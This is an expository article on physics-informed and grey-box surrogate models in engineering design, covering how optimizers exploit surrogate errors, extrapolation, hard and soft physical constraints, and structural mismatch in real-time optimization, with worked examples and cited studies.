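# Physics-informed and grey-box surrogate models under optimization: robustness gained and bias added

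## How optimizers exploit surrogate models, and how physics can be built in

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow or costly simulation or experiment. Engineers use it to search for a good design, then check the designs it finds against the original, called the high-fidelity model. The high-fidelity model might be a program that solves the equations of airflow around a wing, a finite-element simulation of a circuit module as it cools, or a pilot reactor in a laboratory. The optimizer is the algorithm that runs the search. It proposes designs, compares their predicted values and uses the comparison to propose more.

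Optimizers use surrogate models because simulations take much longer to run. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems*, list repeated runs of computationally demanding solvers among the reasons classical methods are inefficient on real problems. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, a benchmark for aircraft wing design, report an average of about 30 processor-core hours per flow simulation, against about a second for a learned model that estimates the same lift and drag. A search in their benchmark may use up to 4,096 predictions but only 32 simulations. In electronics, Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, needed 2.9 hours for each simulation of a power module, the part that switches the current in an electric car, and milliseconds for each prediction. One of Yeh's searches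 used 20,000 predictions, and the same number of simulations, run one after another, would take more than six years.

### Why the best prediction is usually too good

A surrogate's prediction is the true value of a design plus an error, f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). The optimizer works only with the sum, so it favours designs with a large e as well as those with a large f. Exploitation is the resulting drift towards designs whose predicted value is high because the surrogate is wrong there. A false optimum is a design that is best according to the surrogate but poor according to the high-fidelity model. The predicted-to-verified gap is the surrogate's value for the chosen design minus the value obtained by checking it.

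An optimizer can exploit even a well-made surrogate. Suppose a chemical engineer compares reactor designs that all have a true yield of 80%, and the surrogate's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Any single prediction is as likely to be low as high, but the highest of 100 predictions is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. If the engineer picks the design with the highest prediction, the predicted yield will average about 82.5% with 100 designs or 83.9% with 10,000, but the reactor will yield 80%.

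The expected maximum of n normal draws has no exact formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses numerical integration to put it at 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, and also gives a simple upper bound of s√(2 ln n), where s is the standard deviation. The expected maximum grows slowly because the bound does. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 squares n, which doubles ln n and multiplies the bound by only √2.

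*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it. The average disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In the paper's *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the highest estimate among three equally good options is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. This gap falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart. At three it almost vanishes, because the best option then has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

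The reactor example is close to a worst case for errors of this kind, because real designs differ in value and a surrogate's errors at neighbouring designs are nearly equal. This correlation means that 10,000 similar candidates have far fewer than 10,000 independent errors. Late in a search, though, the optimizer has already dropped the poor designs, and the predictions for the rest differ largely because of error.

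An overrated design can also mislead the rest of the search, because many optimizers move a whole population of candidates towards the best design found so far. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) removed the influence of that design, on the suspicion that surrogate error sometimes made it look better than it was, and found that the optimization became significantly more robust.

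### Why extrapolation makes it worse

Extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the region covered by the training data, produces larger errors than random noise does, and these errors are systematic. Suppose the engineer has data from reactors run between 300 and 350 kelvin, where yield rises with temperature, but an unwanted side reaction takes over at 370. A curve fitted to the data keeps rising past 370, so its predictions there are all too high, and the optimizer climbs the curve to the highest temperature the search allows. The gap between predicted and actual yield now depends on how far beyond the data the optimizer can search, and the slow growth of √(2 ln n) no longer limits it.

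Yeh's power modules show the pattern. With one of the two main optimizers, 82% of the designs on the final trade-off front had some layer thickness within 1% of the edge of the design space, where the training data were thinnest. Simulation confirmed the warping predictions there, with a mean error of 0.5%, but predicted stress in the ceramic layer was up to 26% too low at the designs chosen for low stress. The stress surrogate had also fit held-out designs poorly, accounting for only about a third of the variation. The surrogate for strain in the solder accounted for roughly 80% of the variation on held-out designs, but it was still off by up to 33% at the designs chosen for low strain, where it predicted values below any in the database.

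Yeh then added the checked designs to the training data and searched again, which cut the stress error at the designs chosen for low stress to about 10%. No checked design had a stress below the lowest already in the database. Using a finer mesh (the grid on which the simulation solves its equations) shifted the stress values by up to 16% in either direction, so some of the remaining 10% may be simulator error. The original 26% error is probably too large for this to explain.

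For wing design, Yang and colleagues trained a surrogate only on completed simulations, and it often predicts strong performance for shapes on which the simulation breaks down. One of their methods searched the surrogate first and then simulated the 32 best-predicted wings. At low lift, none of its ten runs ended with a valid result, and at medium lift four did. Yang and colleagues caution that a failed simulation does not prove that a wing is physically impossible. The valid results also show exploitation. In one low-lift search, a wing with a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 18.30 scored 16.04 in simulation, and the next wing was predicted to reach 19.08 but scored 15.74.

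Good accuracy on held-out data gives little assurance that a surrogate will be accurate on the designs an optimizer chooses, because the held-out designs resemble the training designs and the optimizer's choices do not. *HFORD* (2026), which presents a method for designing inductors on microchips, describes an "optimization illusion" in which the surrogate predicts an almost perfect match to the target but electromagnetic simulation shows a large miss, even though held-out accuracy was good.

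The clearest demonstration comes from outside engineering. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studied models that assign refugees to cities to raise employment. On synthetic data in which no assignment could do better than chance, the usual evaluation method still estimated gains of around 60%. The paper's theoretical examples show that this bias can persist even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, and even when a second model trained on separate data is used for the evaluation. A small systematic error on the historical data can become a large one on the cases that the optimized policy creates. The argument requires only a biased model and an optimizer, so it should also apply to the design of wings and reactors.

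In high-dimensional problems, an optimizer can leave the training data in more directions. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) considers designs such as protein sequences, where valid candidates occupy only a small part of the space. The model's overestimates lead the optimizer outside that part, to inputs that "fool" the model. The paper proposes conservative training, which lowers the model's predictions on such inputs.

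A surrogate can extrapolate and still lead the optimizer to a good design, and it can disagree with the simulator without being exploited. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026), a study of how to operate oil and gas wells, the surrogate and simulator disagreed in a few cases, mostly near or beyond the edge of the training data. In one case the optimizer had also settled on a different local optimum. The designs were still near the best region and made good starting points for refinement.

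### Black, white and grey boxes

If optimizers exploit surrogate models where data are missing, physical equations are a natural substitute for data there. Models differ in how much of the physics they include.

Take a reactor in which substance A turns into substance B. The engineer chooses the temperature T, the starting concentration c₀ and the running time t, and wants to predict how much A is left. For a simple first-order reaction the balance is

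dc/dt = −k·c,

where c is the concentration of A and k is the reaction rate constant. The engineer trusts the balance. The rate is the hard part, because the catalyst slowly loses its activity in a way that nobody has a good equation for. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, use a reaction of this sort as an example.

A black-box model, such as a neural network that takes T, c₀ and t and returns c, is fitted to data alone. A white-box or mechanistic model consists of physical equations, and only their physical parameters are fitted. For the reactor, it could combine the balance with the Arrhenius law, k = A·exp(−E/RT), where R is the gas constant, and fit only A and E. It would have no term for the ageing catalyst. A grey-box model combines physical equations with a part learned from data. Here it would keep the balance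 and use a network to predict k from the temperature, concentration and time. Process engineers tend to call such models hybrid, while control engineers say grey-box.

Schweidtmann and colleagues give a small example of the benefit of building in physics. Three factors affect a response, and the engineer wants to estimate each factor's effect and the interactions. With two settings per factor, that takes 2³ = 8 experiments. If theory already fixes the effect of the third factor as x₃/(x₃ + p), with p a constant, four experiments are enough, and the model can predict at values of x₃ that nobody has tried. Extrapolation in x₃ is then limited by the range over which the mechanism holds, rather than by the range of the data.

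Building a wrong equation into a surrogate biases every prediction towards that equation's form, and Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid model may then do worse than a plain neural network. When no choice of parameters can remove the error, the model has a structural mismatch.

### Ways to build physics in

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, a survey by Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022), notes that physical knowledge can enter a learned model through its data, architecture, training objective, training algorithm or the way it makes predictions. For design work, it matters most whether a law is a hard constraint, which the model's form makes impossible to violate, or a soft constraint, which the model is only penalized for violating during training. Engineers mostly use six constructions to build physics into a model.

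- A law fixed by the model's form. The network predicts only the concentration of A, and a last, unlearned step computes that of B as c₀ − c. Mass then balances for every input, however far from the data, so this is a hard constraint.
- A penalty in training. The training objective adds to the data error a term for breaking the equation, such as λ·(dc/dt + k·c)² averaged over sample points, where λ sets the weight. Neural networks trained this way go by the name of physics-informed neural networks, and the constraint is soft.
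- Dimensionless or symmetry-respecting inputs. With a constant k, the fraction of A that has reacted depends only on the product k·t, so a model that takes this one pure number as input treats a slow reaction over a long time and a fast one over a short time as the same case. Symmetry works in a similar way: a model of a wind farm can use a form whose output stays the same when someone renumbers the turbines.
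- A physical model plus a learned correction, the parallel structure. The white-box model makes its prediction, and a network adds an estimate of what the equations leave out. Schweidtmann and colleagues expect the correction to help mainly within the range of its training data.
- A learned quantity inside physical equations, the serial structure. This is the grey-box reactor, with a network for k inside the mass balance. The balance holds whatever value of k the network returns.
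- A coarse solver inside the network. A quick, crude simulation, say one that treats a long reactor as a chain of three well-mixed tanks, sits between learned layers. Training adjusts those layers until the output matches the high-fidelity model, and each prediction still passes through a solved set of equations.

The difference between hard and soft constraints shows up during optimization, because training enforces a soft penalty only at its sample points. *Co4ICF* (2026), a paper on laser pulses for nuclear fusion, warns that surrogates of this type can degrade sharply on inputs outside their training data, which is where iterative optimizers search.

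Penalties can also act on the proposed designs instead of on the surrogate, but they have similar limits. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), a physics penalty helps weed out implausible pulses, but the network that generates pulses can still produce ones for which the surrogate is inaccurate. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) describes its penalties and validity checks as practical safeguards with no general guarantee against exploitation.

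A hard constraint guarantees only that the model obeys the law it encodes. A reactor model with the mass balance built into its form cannot predict a yield of 104%, but it can still predict 95% where the true yield is 60%. If the learned rate constant k is too high at some untested temperature, the optimizer can exploit that error without violating the mass balance.

### Three positions

Some engineers want to build physics in wherever they can, because a model that obeys the right laws has fewer ways to be wrong where data are missing. Their evidence includes a robot that learned to swing a ball into a cup using such a model. Others distrust simplified physics, because an optimizer can exploit a wrong equation as easily as a bad fit, and more data will not correct the equation. Still others prefer to fit a flexible surrogate to data, check it often against the high-fidelity model, and retrain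 it on the results.

Much of the disagreement is about which laws rule out false optima, and how strictly to impose a law that engineers know is incomplete. A mass balance rules out yields above 100%, but a side reaction that turns B into waste also conserves mass, so the balance would not stop an optimizer from running the reactor too hot. If the balance omits a leak, a hard constraint builds that error into every prediction. A soft constraint lets the data move the model closer to the truth, but no longer guarantees that predictions satisfy the balance.

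Building the balance into a model's form removes one way to detect exploitation before running the full check. A black-box model's prediction of 104% is visibly impossible, but a model with the balance built in never predicts such a value, even when its prediction is just as wrong.

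## The case for built-in physics

One reason to build physics into a surrogate is that parameters such as mass and length have the same value everywhere, so an engineer can estimate them under one set of conditions and use them under others. By contrast, training a neural network sets its weights only to reproduce the data, and nothing keeps its output realistic elsewhere.

A pendulum shows how much built-in physics can matter. It obeys θ″ = −(g/L)·sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is its length, the only unknown. Recordings of swings of up to 10 degrees are enough to estimate L, and the equation then predicts swings of 120 degrees as well. A black-box model can fit the same recordings almost as well with a straight line as with a sine, because sin θ differs from θ by at most 0.5% up to 10 degrees. If the model continues the straight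 line, it overstates the restoring acceleration at 120 degrees by a factor of 2.4, and an optimizer that uses the model to plan large swings will plan them with that error.

More recordings would fix this, since anyone can push a pendulum harder, but they cannot fix errors at states that never occur. A ball on a 40 cm string is never 45 cm from the string's other end, so no recording will contain that state, and a model fitted to recordings alone can predict anything there. An engineer could invent training examples for that region, but would need the physics of the string to do it. Testing designs on the real equipment leaves the same gap. When a plan fails because it relies on an impossible state, the run adds data on where the ball did go. That may make the model more accurate near the 40 cm limit, but it adds no data on states beyond it.

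### A ball in a cup

The best evidence for this position comes from Lutter, Silberbauer and colleagues (2020). *Differentiable Physics Models for Real-world Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* tested a robot arm on ball in a cup, in which the arm has to swing up a ball hanging on a string from a cup and catch it in the cup. An optimizer searched for the arm movement that scored highest according to a model of the arm, string and ball, and the researchers then ran that movement on the real arm. The search was offline, meaning no trial on the arm could correct the model during the search. Lutter and colleagues chose this setting because it leaves a model most open to exploitation by the optimizer.

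In this game the string is usually taut, so most of the data have the ball as far from the cup as it can go. The string is also taut during a good swing, so a small error is enough to put the predicted ball farther away than the string allows.

The physical model treats the arm as a chain of rigid links and the ball as a point mass, and it contains the string as an inequality, |x| ≤ r, where x is the vector from cup to ball and r is the length of the string. While the string is slack, the ball falls freely. When the string is taut, the model adds a pull towards the cup with tension

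m·(v²/r + n·(g − a)),

where m is the ball's mass, v its speed relative to the cup, n the unit vector from cup to ball, g gravity and a the acceleration of the cup. This is exactly the force that stops the distance from growing, and a correction term pushes the ball back if numerical error lets it stray past r. Fitting adjusts only physical quantities, such as the masses of the links, the length of the string and the position of the cup relative to the last joint. It works on the square root of each mass, so no fit can produce a negative one.

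The four minutes of data consisted of fast arm movements, for fitting the arm's parameters, and slow ones that set the ball swinging. No recording contained a swing-up, so the physical model had to extrapolate to plan one.

The physical model was compared with a feed-forward neural network and an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one time step to the next. Each network only had to predict the ball's acceleration from the movements of the ball and the arm's last joint. The networks also had two advantages. Their training data included everything the physical model had generated during its own evaluation, including successful swing-ups. The optimizer also scored their movements with the true reward, whereas it scored the physical model's movements using that model's prediction of where the cup was.

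Lutter and colleagues tested the optimized movements in the physics simulator MuJoCo and then on the arm. The table shows the share of movements that landed the ball in the cup with a 40 cm string, counting only the optimizer's ten best runs for each model.

| Model | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM network | 0% | 0% |
| Physical model, measured parameters | 64% | 0% |
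| Physical model, fitted parameters | 52% | 60% |

With either network, the predicted ball almost immediately left its place below the cup and moved to positions the string would not allow. Predictions from those positions were close to random, and in some of them the ball "teleports into the cup". The optimizer found arm movements that triggered these jumps because the jumps were scored as catches. Repeated runs produced very different movements, which suggests that the networks contained many such exploitable errors. On the real arm, the movements planned with the feed-forward network did not even resemble a swing-up.

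The physical model with measured parameters did best in simulation but failed every time on the real arm, where the ball overshot and bounced off it. The MuJoCo simulation favours this model because both use the same rigid-body mechanics for the arm, though MuJoCo simulates the string differently, as a chain of small rigid bodies. The model's equations leave out the real arm's cable drives and sticking joints. Fitting the parameters to data from the arm raised the success rate to 60%, perhaps because the fitted values compensated for some of these missing effects, though this can also hide a wrong model. The fitted model succeeded 30% of the time with a 35 cm string and 60% with a 45 cm string. When the arm repeated the best movement for the 40 cm string, it caught the ball in 90% of attempts.

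These rates describe the ten best of 50 runs on the robot. If the runs were ranked by their results on the robot, the success rate over all 50 would be lower, but still above that of the networks, which never succeeded.

The same researchers' follow-up, *A Differentiable Newton-Euler Algorithm for Real-World Robotics* (Lutter, Silberbauer and colleagues, 2021), concludes that the long-term predictions of such models "might not be highly accurate but cannot be exploited". The row for measured parameters contradicts this, because the movements the optimizer found with that model were false optima. The physical model did prevent exploitation through impossible states. Its failures with fitted parameters were near misses, in which the ball bounced off the rim of the cup or the arm, and these are much easier to repair than random movements.

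Unlike most tests of built-in physics, this one used a physical machine, which was not guaranteed to obey the model's equations. The task still suits the method because it depends on one law, the constraint imposed by the string, which engineers know exactly. Lutter and colleagues claim an advantage only for heavily constrained tasks whose mechanical structure is known, and they had to supply much of that structure. When they tried to learn the arm's geometry together with its masses, the data were too ambiguous to produce an accurate model. The black-box networks also had nothing to keep the optimizer near the data, such as the conservative training that Trabucco and colleagues proposed, so the experiment compares physics only with unguarded networks.

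The 2020 experiment did not include a grey-box model of the string. The follow-up does put learned parts into the equations, but only to predict the motion of a cart-pole and a rotating pendulum, without an optimizer. The learned part is friction, which simple mechanical formulas describe poorly. In one version, a network supplies the size of the friction and the formula makes it oppose the motion, so the learned part can only remove energy from the machine. In other versions, a network may add any torque. These unrestricted versions often learned to add energy, even from noise-free simulated data. Many of their predicted movements diverged from the training region, while those of the versions that could only lose energy stayed within it. All the models predicted about equally well over short horizons, so a test of short-term accuracy would not have distinguished them.

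### Splitting one unknown into several

Engineers know nearly all the mechanics of a robot arm, but a chemical plant usually contains steps for which nobody has a good equation. For such plants, process engineers use a counting argument to support built-in physics.

Suppose a substance flows through three reactors in a row, each with its own catalyst, and undergoes a first-order reaction in all of them. The engineer chooses a temperature and a catalyst load for each reactor, which makes six settings. The fraction of the substance left at the end is

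exp(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂ + k₃t₃)),

where tᵢ is the fixed time spent in reactor i and kᵢ is its rate constant, an unknown function of that reactor's two settings. A black-box model has to learn one function of six variables. Covering them at ten levels each takes 10⁶, or a million, runs. A grey-box model that contains the formula has to learn three functions of two variables, which takes 3 × 10² = 300 runs. The engineer can vary one reactor at a time and measure only what leaves the last one, because the logarithm of the remaining fraction is a sum with one term per reactor.

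The difference matters in practice because runs are expensive. Schweidtmann and colleagues mention that a single 250-millilitre run with mammalian cells costs several hundred dollars. At that price, a million runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The split also changes which designs require extrapolation. An optimizer will often combine settings that nobody has combined, such as all three reactors at their hottest. If the engineer varied one reactor at a time, a black-box model has no data near that design, but the grey-box model has data on each reactor's settings and only has to add the terms. Checking a design also improves the grey-box model more than the black-box one. An error in k₁ at one pair of settings affects all 10,000 designs on the grid that share the pair, so a run that exposes the error can correct the predictions for all of them.

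In *Structured hybrid modelling*, a talk from the chemical company Bayer, Schuppert states the general result that a hybrid model's ability to extrapolate depends only on the complexity of its black boxes, even when the flowsheet connecting them is complicated. The result requires that the flowsheet match the structure of the real process and reduce the dimension of the data, and that engineers be able to identify the model from measurements on the process as a whole.

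The example assumes that the three reactors meet these conditions. Suppose instead that a by-product of the first reactor poisons the catalyst in the second. The rate k₂ then depends on four settings, but the 300 runs don't show this because they varied one reactor at a time. The model can fit every run perfectly and still be wrong when both reactors move away from their usual settings, and an optimizer will try such combinations.

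Schweidtmann and colleagues use a distinction from their co-author von Stosch that helps to locate such errors. Structuring knowledge is about which variables affect which, for example that k₂ depends on nothing in the first reactor. Forming knowledge is about the shape of a relation, such as the exponential decay of a first-order reaction. The position of the learned part also matters. If known equations combine two inputs into one quantity that a network then takes as its input, new values of the two inputs are safe only while that quantity stays within the range of the training data.

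*Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (2026) compares mechanistic and hybrid models of a pilot-scale crystallizer by holding out one whole batch at a time, so each model has to predict a run it has no data from. This is meant to reveal weak extrapolation, which ordinary held-out tests can miss.

### A coarse solver inside the network

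When engineers have equations for the whole problem but solving them is slow, they can build a fast, coarse solver into the surrogate. *Physics-enhanced deep surrogates for PDEs* (Pestourie, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) does this for partial differential equations, which describe phenomena such as heat flow and light. In one of its problems, the surrogate predicts the heat flow through a plate with 25 holes from the holes' widths. The high-fidelity model solves the heat equation on a fine grid with a resolution of 100, while the coarse solver uses 5 × 5 cells, one per hole.

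The surrogate's neural network takes the 25 widths and produces a 5 × 5 map of how well each cell conducts heat. The surrogate mixes this map with a plain average of the real plate, in proportions that it also learns. Its prediction is the heat flow that the coarse solver computes through the mixed map.

The network changes only the solver's input, so predictions keep the solver's conservation laws. Each prediction is a correct coarse solution for some plate, though not necessarily the one the designer proposed. The coarse solver must also be able to produce the full range of values found in the high-fidelity model, because the network cannot extend the solver's range by changing its input.

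Pestourie and colleagues compared their surrogate with ensembles of plain networks of similar size. The table gives the average error on held-out designs.

| Problem (number of inputs) | Coarse solver alone | Physics-enhanced, about 1,000 simulations | Network alone, about 1,000 | Network alone, about 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (16) | 13.5% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Diffusion (25) | 8.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
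| Reaction and diffusion (16) | 38.1% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Reaction and diffusion (25) | 36.7% | 5.5% | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| Light through a layered structure (10) | 124% | 19% | 56% | 15% |

From results like these, Pestourie and colleagues conclude that their surrogate is up to three times as accurate with little data, and that it needs at least 100 times less data to reach an error of about 5%. The second claim deserves some caution because the plain networks barely improved when their data grew a hundredfold. Something other than data was probably limiting them, and a larger network might have made better use of 100,000 simulations. The hundredfold saving at this accuracy does not hold for the light problem. There the physics-enhanced surrogate was trained by active learning, which runs new simulations where the surrogate is least certain, and a plain network reached the same 19% error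 with 10,000 simulations.

In the diffusion and light problems, the coarse solver uses the same equation as the high-fidelity model on a coarser grid, so the built-in physics is correct except for its resolution. The reaction problems are a harder test because the coarse solver leaves out the reaction term entirely. The gain over a plain network was still large, so built-in physics can help even when it is incomplete. None of these figures comes from designs that an optimizer chose.

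In *Physics-Enhanced Deep Surrogate for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation*, Varagnolo, Romano and Pestourie (2025) designed silicon with pores 10 nanometres wide, using a surrogate with the ordinary heat equation built in. At that scale, the heat equation overestimates conductivity by 220% on average, because the vibrations that carry heat strike the pore walls before they have scattered much inside the material. But it is about 2,300 times faster than the correct equation, which takes about three minutes per design.

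With 300 simulations and active learning, the surrogate's average held-out error was 5.1%. Without active learning it was 6.7%, compared with 7.7% for a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction) and 11.0% for plain networks. The surrogate's advantage shrank with more data. With 2,000 simulations and no active learning, the errors were 4.1% for the surrogate, 4.5% for the Gaussian process and 4.9% for plain networks.

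Varagnolo and colleagues also trained the models only on designs with a conductivity of up to 20 watts per metre-kelvin and tested them on designs above 45. The error was 12.7% for the physics-enhanced surrogate, 56.7% for the plain network and 54.2% for the Gaussian process. This is the clearest evidence in the work that built-in physics improves extrapolation, but the test favoured the physics-enhanced surrogate. The ordinary heat equation becomes more accurate as conductivity rises, so the surrogate was extrapolating towards the region where its built-in physics is nearly right.

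The optimizer searched about 33 million pore patterns for ones that would hit eight target conductivities. With active learning, designs from the physics-enhanced surrogate missed their targets by 4.0% on average, compared with 2.4% when the optimizer used the slow equation directly. Without active learning, they missed by 8.4%. Designs from an ordinary Gaussian process missed by 7.4% without active learning and 9.0% with it. The physics-enhanced surrogate therefore did clearly better than the Gaussian process only when combined with active learning. Without it, the physics-enhanced surrogate's designs were slightly worse, even though its held-out error was lower at every training set size. Eight targets are too few to draw much from a difference of one percentage point, but these results provide no evidence that the embedded solver alone protected the search.

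Surrogate errors also do less harm when optimizing toward a target than when maximizing. An optimizer with a target conductivity of 30 will not favor a design that the surrogate wrongly predicts to have a conductivity of 60.

### A distillation stage with its balances written in

*Bayesian Optimization for Partially Known Systems using Hybrid Models* (Cramer, Kutschat and colleagues, 2026) uses built-in physics to reduce the number of experiments. Bayesian optimization fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the trials so far. It chooses the next trial by weighing predicted value against uncertainty, runs it and refits the model. In the standard form, the Gaussian process predicts the objective directly from the settings. The hybrid form keeps every known equation and uses a Gaussian process only for the missing one.

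Their example is a flash unit, a single stage of distillation that splits a mixture of water and acetic acid into vapour and liquid. The optimizer chooses temperature and pressure. The objective penalizes vapour that differs from 66% water, and adds costs for temperature and for pressure that differs from the atmosphere's. The known equations are

- F = D + B: the feed F leaves as vapour D or liquid B,
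- F·z = D·y + B·x: the same balance for water alone, where z, y and x are its fractions in the feed, vapour and liquid,
- p·y = P·x·γ: the modified form of Raoult's law, which links vapour to liquid at total pressure p.

Here P is the vapour pressure of pure water, calculated from temperature with a standard formula, and γ is the activity coefficient, which corrects for attraction and repulsion between unlike molecules. The Gaussian process learns only γ, as a function of temperature and x. Far from any data it returns to γ = 1, the textbook approximation of an ideal mixture.

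Each search began with three trials. The hybrid method found a near-optimal design after as few as one more trial. After four, its average distance from the best possible objective value was two orders of magnitude smaller than the standard method's after 25. None of the standard runs converged within 25 trials.

The hybrid model's advantage comes from having a simpler unknown to learn and from containing the formula for the objective. It does not come from learning a function of fewer variables, because γ depends on two variables, as the objective does. With the weights Cramer and colleagues list, the temperature term varies by about 300 over the permitted range, while the purity penalty cannot exceed about 12 for any vapour richer in water than the feed. The hybrid model contained the temperature term as a formula, while the standard method had to learn it from trials. An engineer could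 also give a black-box method that term, which would make the comparison closer.

The test problem also obeyed the built-in physics exactly. The "plant" was a simulation that used the same balances and the same form of Raoult's law, with an established formula supplying the true γ. The training data depended on these equations too, because γ cannot be measured directly and has to be calculated from measured x. Any error in the equations would therefore pass into the values that the Gaussian process learns from. Real acetic acid would introduce such an error, because its molecules pair up in the vapour and the model assumes an ideal gas. The learned γ would have to absorb the difference. Cramer and colleagues leave the study of equation errors, noisy measurements and real experiments to future work.

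## The case against trusting simplified physics

Much of the physics that engineers build into surrogates is only approximate. The equations may ignore a side reaction, treat a tank as perfectly mixed or assume that a pipe loses no heat, and these simplifications often make a process look better than it is. Engineers who distrust simplified physics argue that an optimizer will exploit these errors, because the surrogate does not penalize losses that its equations omit.

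Suppose a model of a process leaves out a loss ℓ(u) that grows with the setting u. If the true yield is f(u), the model predicts f(u) + ℓ(u). At the true optimum f has zero slope, but the prediction is still rising because ℓ is, so the optimizer goes past the optimum to settings where the missing loss is larger. A black-box surrogate usually overestimates at some settings and underestimates at others, whereas an omitted loss makes every prediction too high, most of all where the loss is greatest.

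Suppose a reactor's true yield is 4u − u², where u is the catalyst load in arbitrary units. The catalyst makes 4u of product, and a side reaction destroys u² of it. The best load is u = 2, which yields 4. If the engineer's equations include only half of the loss, the model is 4u − 0.5u². Its optimum is u = 4, where it predicts a yield of 8 but the real reactor yields nothing. The robot arm's physical model with measured parameters also failed because of what its equations left out.

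### Why refitting does not help

An engineer who saw a yield of zero would adjust the model and try again. Chemical engineers call this cycle real-time optimization. Every few hours or days, or after a disturbance, they fit the model's parameters to the latest measurements from the real process, which they call the plant. They then compute the best settings for the refitted model and apply them to the plant.

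In the yield example, the engineer would refit the coefficient θ in the model θu − 0.5u². One measurement is enough to determine it. Setting θu − 0.5u² equal to the measured yield 4u − u² gives θ = 4 − 0.5u. The refitted model has its maximum at u = θ, so the next setting is

u(next) = 4 − 0.5u.

The table follows this rule from a lucky start at the true optimum.

| Run | Setting u | Predicted yield | Measured yield | Refitted θ |
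|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.13 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 3.44 | 2.63 |
| Limit | 2.67 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 2.67 |

Each cycle halves the distance to u = 2.67, so the procedure settles there from any starting point. The yield there is 3.56, 11% below the best. The model predicts this yield exactly and has its maximum at this setting, so the engineer has no reason from the fit or the optimizer to change the setting.

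Another measurement at u = 2.67 gives the same θ. Better instruments would not fix this, because the example has no measurement noise, and neither would data from a wider range. If the engineer measures the yield at many loads spread evenly between 0 and 4 and fits θ to all of them by least squares, θ comes out at 2.5, and adding more measurements does not change it. The model's optimum is then at 2.5, where the reactor yields 3.75. No single θ can give the model both the right yield and the right slope at the true optimum, because the yield requires θ = 3 and the slope requires θ = 2.

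The usual check before trusting a design would also miss this error, because the predicted and verified yields match at u = 2.67 even though the design is a false optimum. The engineer would have to measure a neighbouring setting to detect it. At u = 2.5, the model predicts a yield of 3.54, slightly lower than at u = 2.67, but the reactor gives 3.75.

The yield model has a structural mismatch because no constant θ matches the reactor at every load; a match would require θ = 4 − 0.5u. Marchetti (2009), in *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization*, calls a model structurally correct if some setting of its parameters reproduces the plant's outputs, along with their slopes and curvatures, throughout the permitted range. Bonvin and Srinivasan, in *On the Use of Models for Dynamic Real-Time Optimization*, say that repeated refitting works well when there is no structural mismatch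 and the plant's movements carry enough information to estimate the parameters, but that these conditions are rarely met in practice.

### Point-wise model adequacy

A model does not have to be structurally correct to lead an optimizer to the right place. Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, proposed a weaker requirement, point-wise model adequacy: some parameter setting must give the model an optimum where the plant has its own. For a predicted yield f̂(u, θ) and a plant optimum u*, there must be a θ for which

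- ∂f̂/∂u = 0 at u* (the first-order condition), and
- ∂²f̂/∂u² < 0 at u* (the second-order condition).

The first condition makes the model's curve flat at u*, and the second makes that flat point a peak. When the engineer controls several settings, both conditions must hold in every direction. If the plant's optimum lies at a limit, such as a maximum temperature, the model's optimum must lie at the same limit, and the two conditions apply only to moves along it.

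Marchetti gives the example of a plant whose cost is (u − 1)², which is lowest at u = 1. The model 2(u − θ)² has the wrong steepness but is adequate, because θ = 1 puts its minimum in the right place. The model θ + u² is inadequate because its minimum is at u = 0 whatever the value of θ. Large prediction errors can be harmless. Matias and Jäschke (2020), in *Online Model Maintenance in Real-time Optimization Methods*, give a model that overstates a process's cost eightfold at every setting but still has exactly the right optimum.

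The yield model θu − 0.5u² passes the adequacy test, since θ = 2 gives it a peak at u = 2. But refitting never selects θ = 2, because the model would then predict a yield of 2 at that load, where the reactor gives 4. For a plant that engineers run by repeated refitting, Marchetti therefore also requires that the θ that puts the optimum in the right place be the one that best fits the measurements. This is hard to satisfy because the best fit alone gives one equation for each parameter, which leaves no freedom to meet the conditions on the slope. *Model Structure and Adjustable Parameter Selection for Operations Optimization* (Forbes, 1994) lists point-wise adequacy as only one of three necessary conditions for reaching the plant's optimum. Engineers also cannot run the test directly on a real plant, because it requires knowing u*.

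Researchers can check a simplified model for adequacy on a simulated plant. Forbes and colleagues did this for two simplified reaction schemes, using the reactor of the Williams-Otto plant, a standard test case in this field. Marchetti works through a two-reaction scheme for the same reactor in detail.

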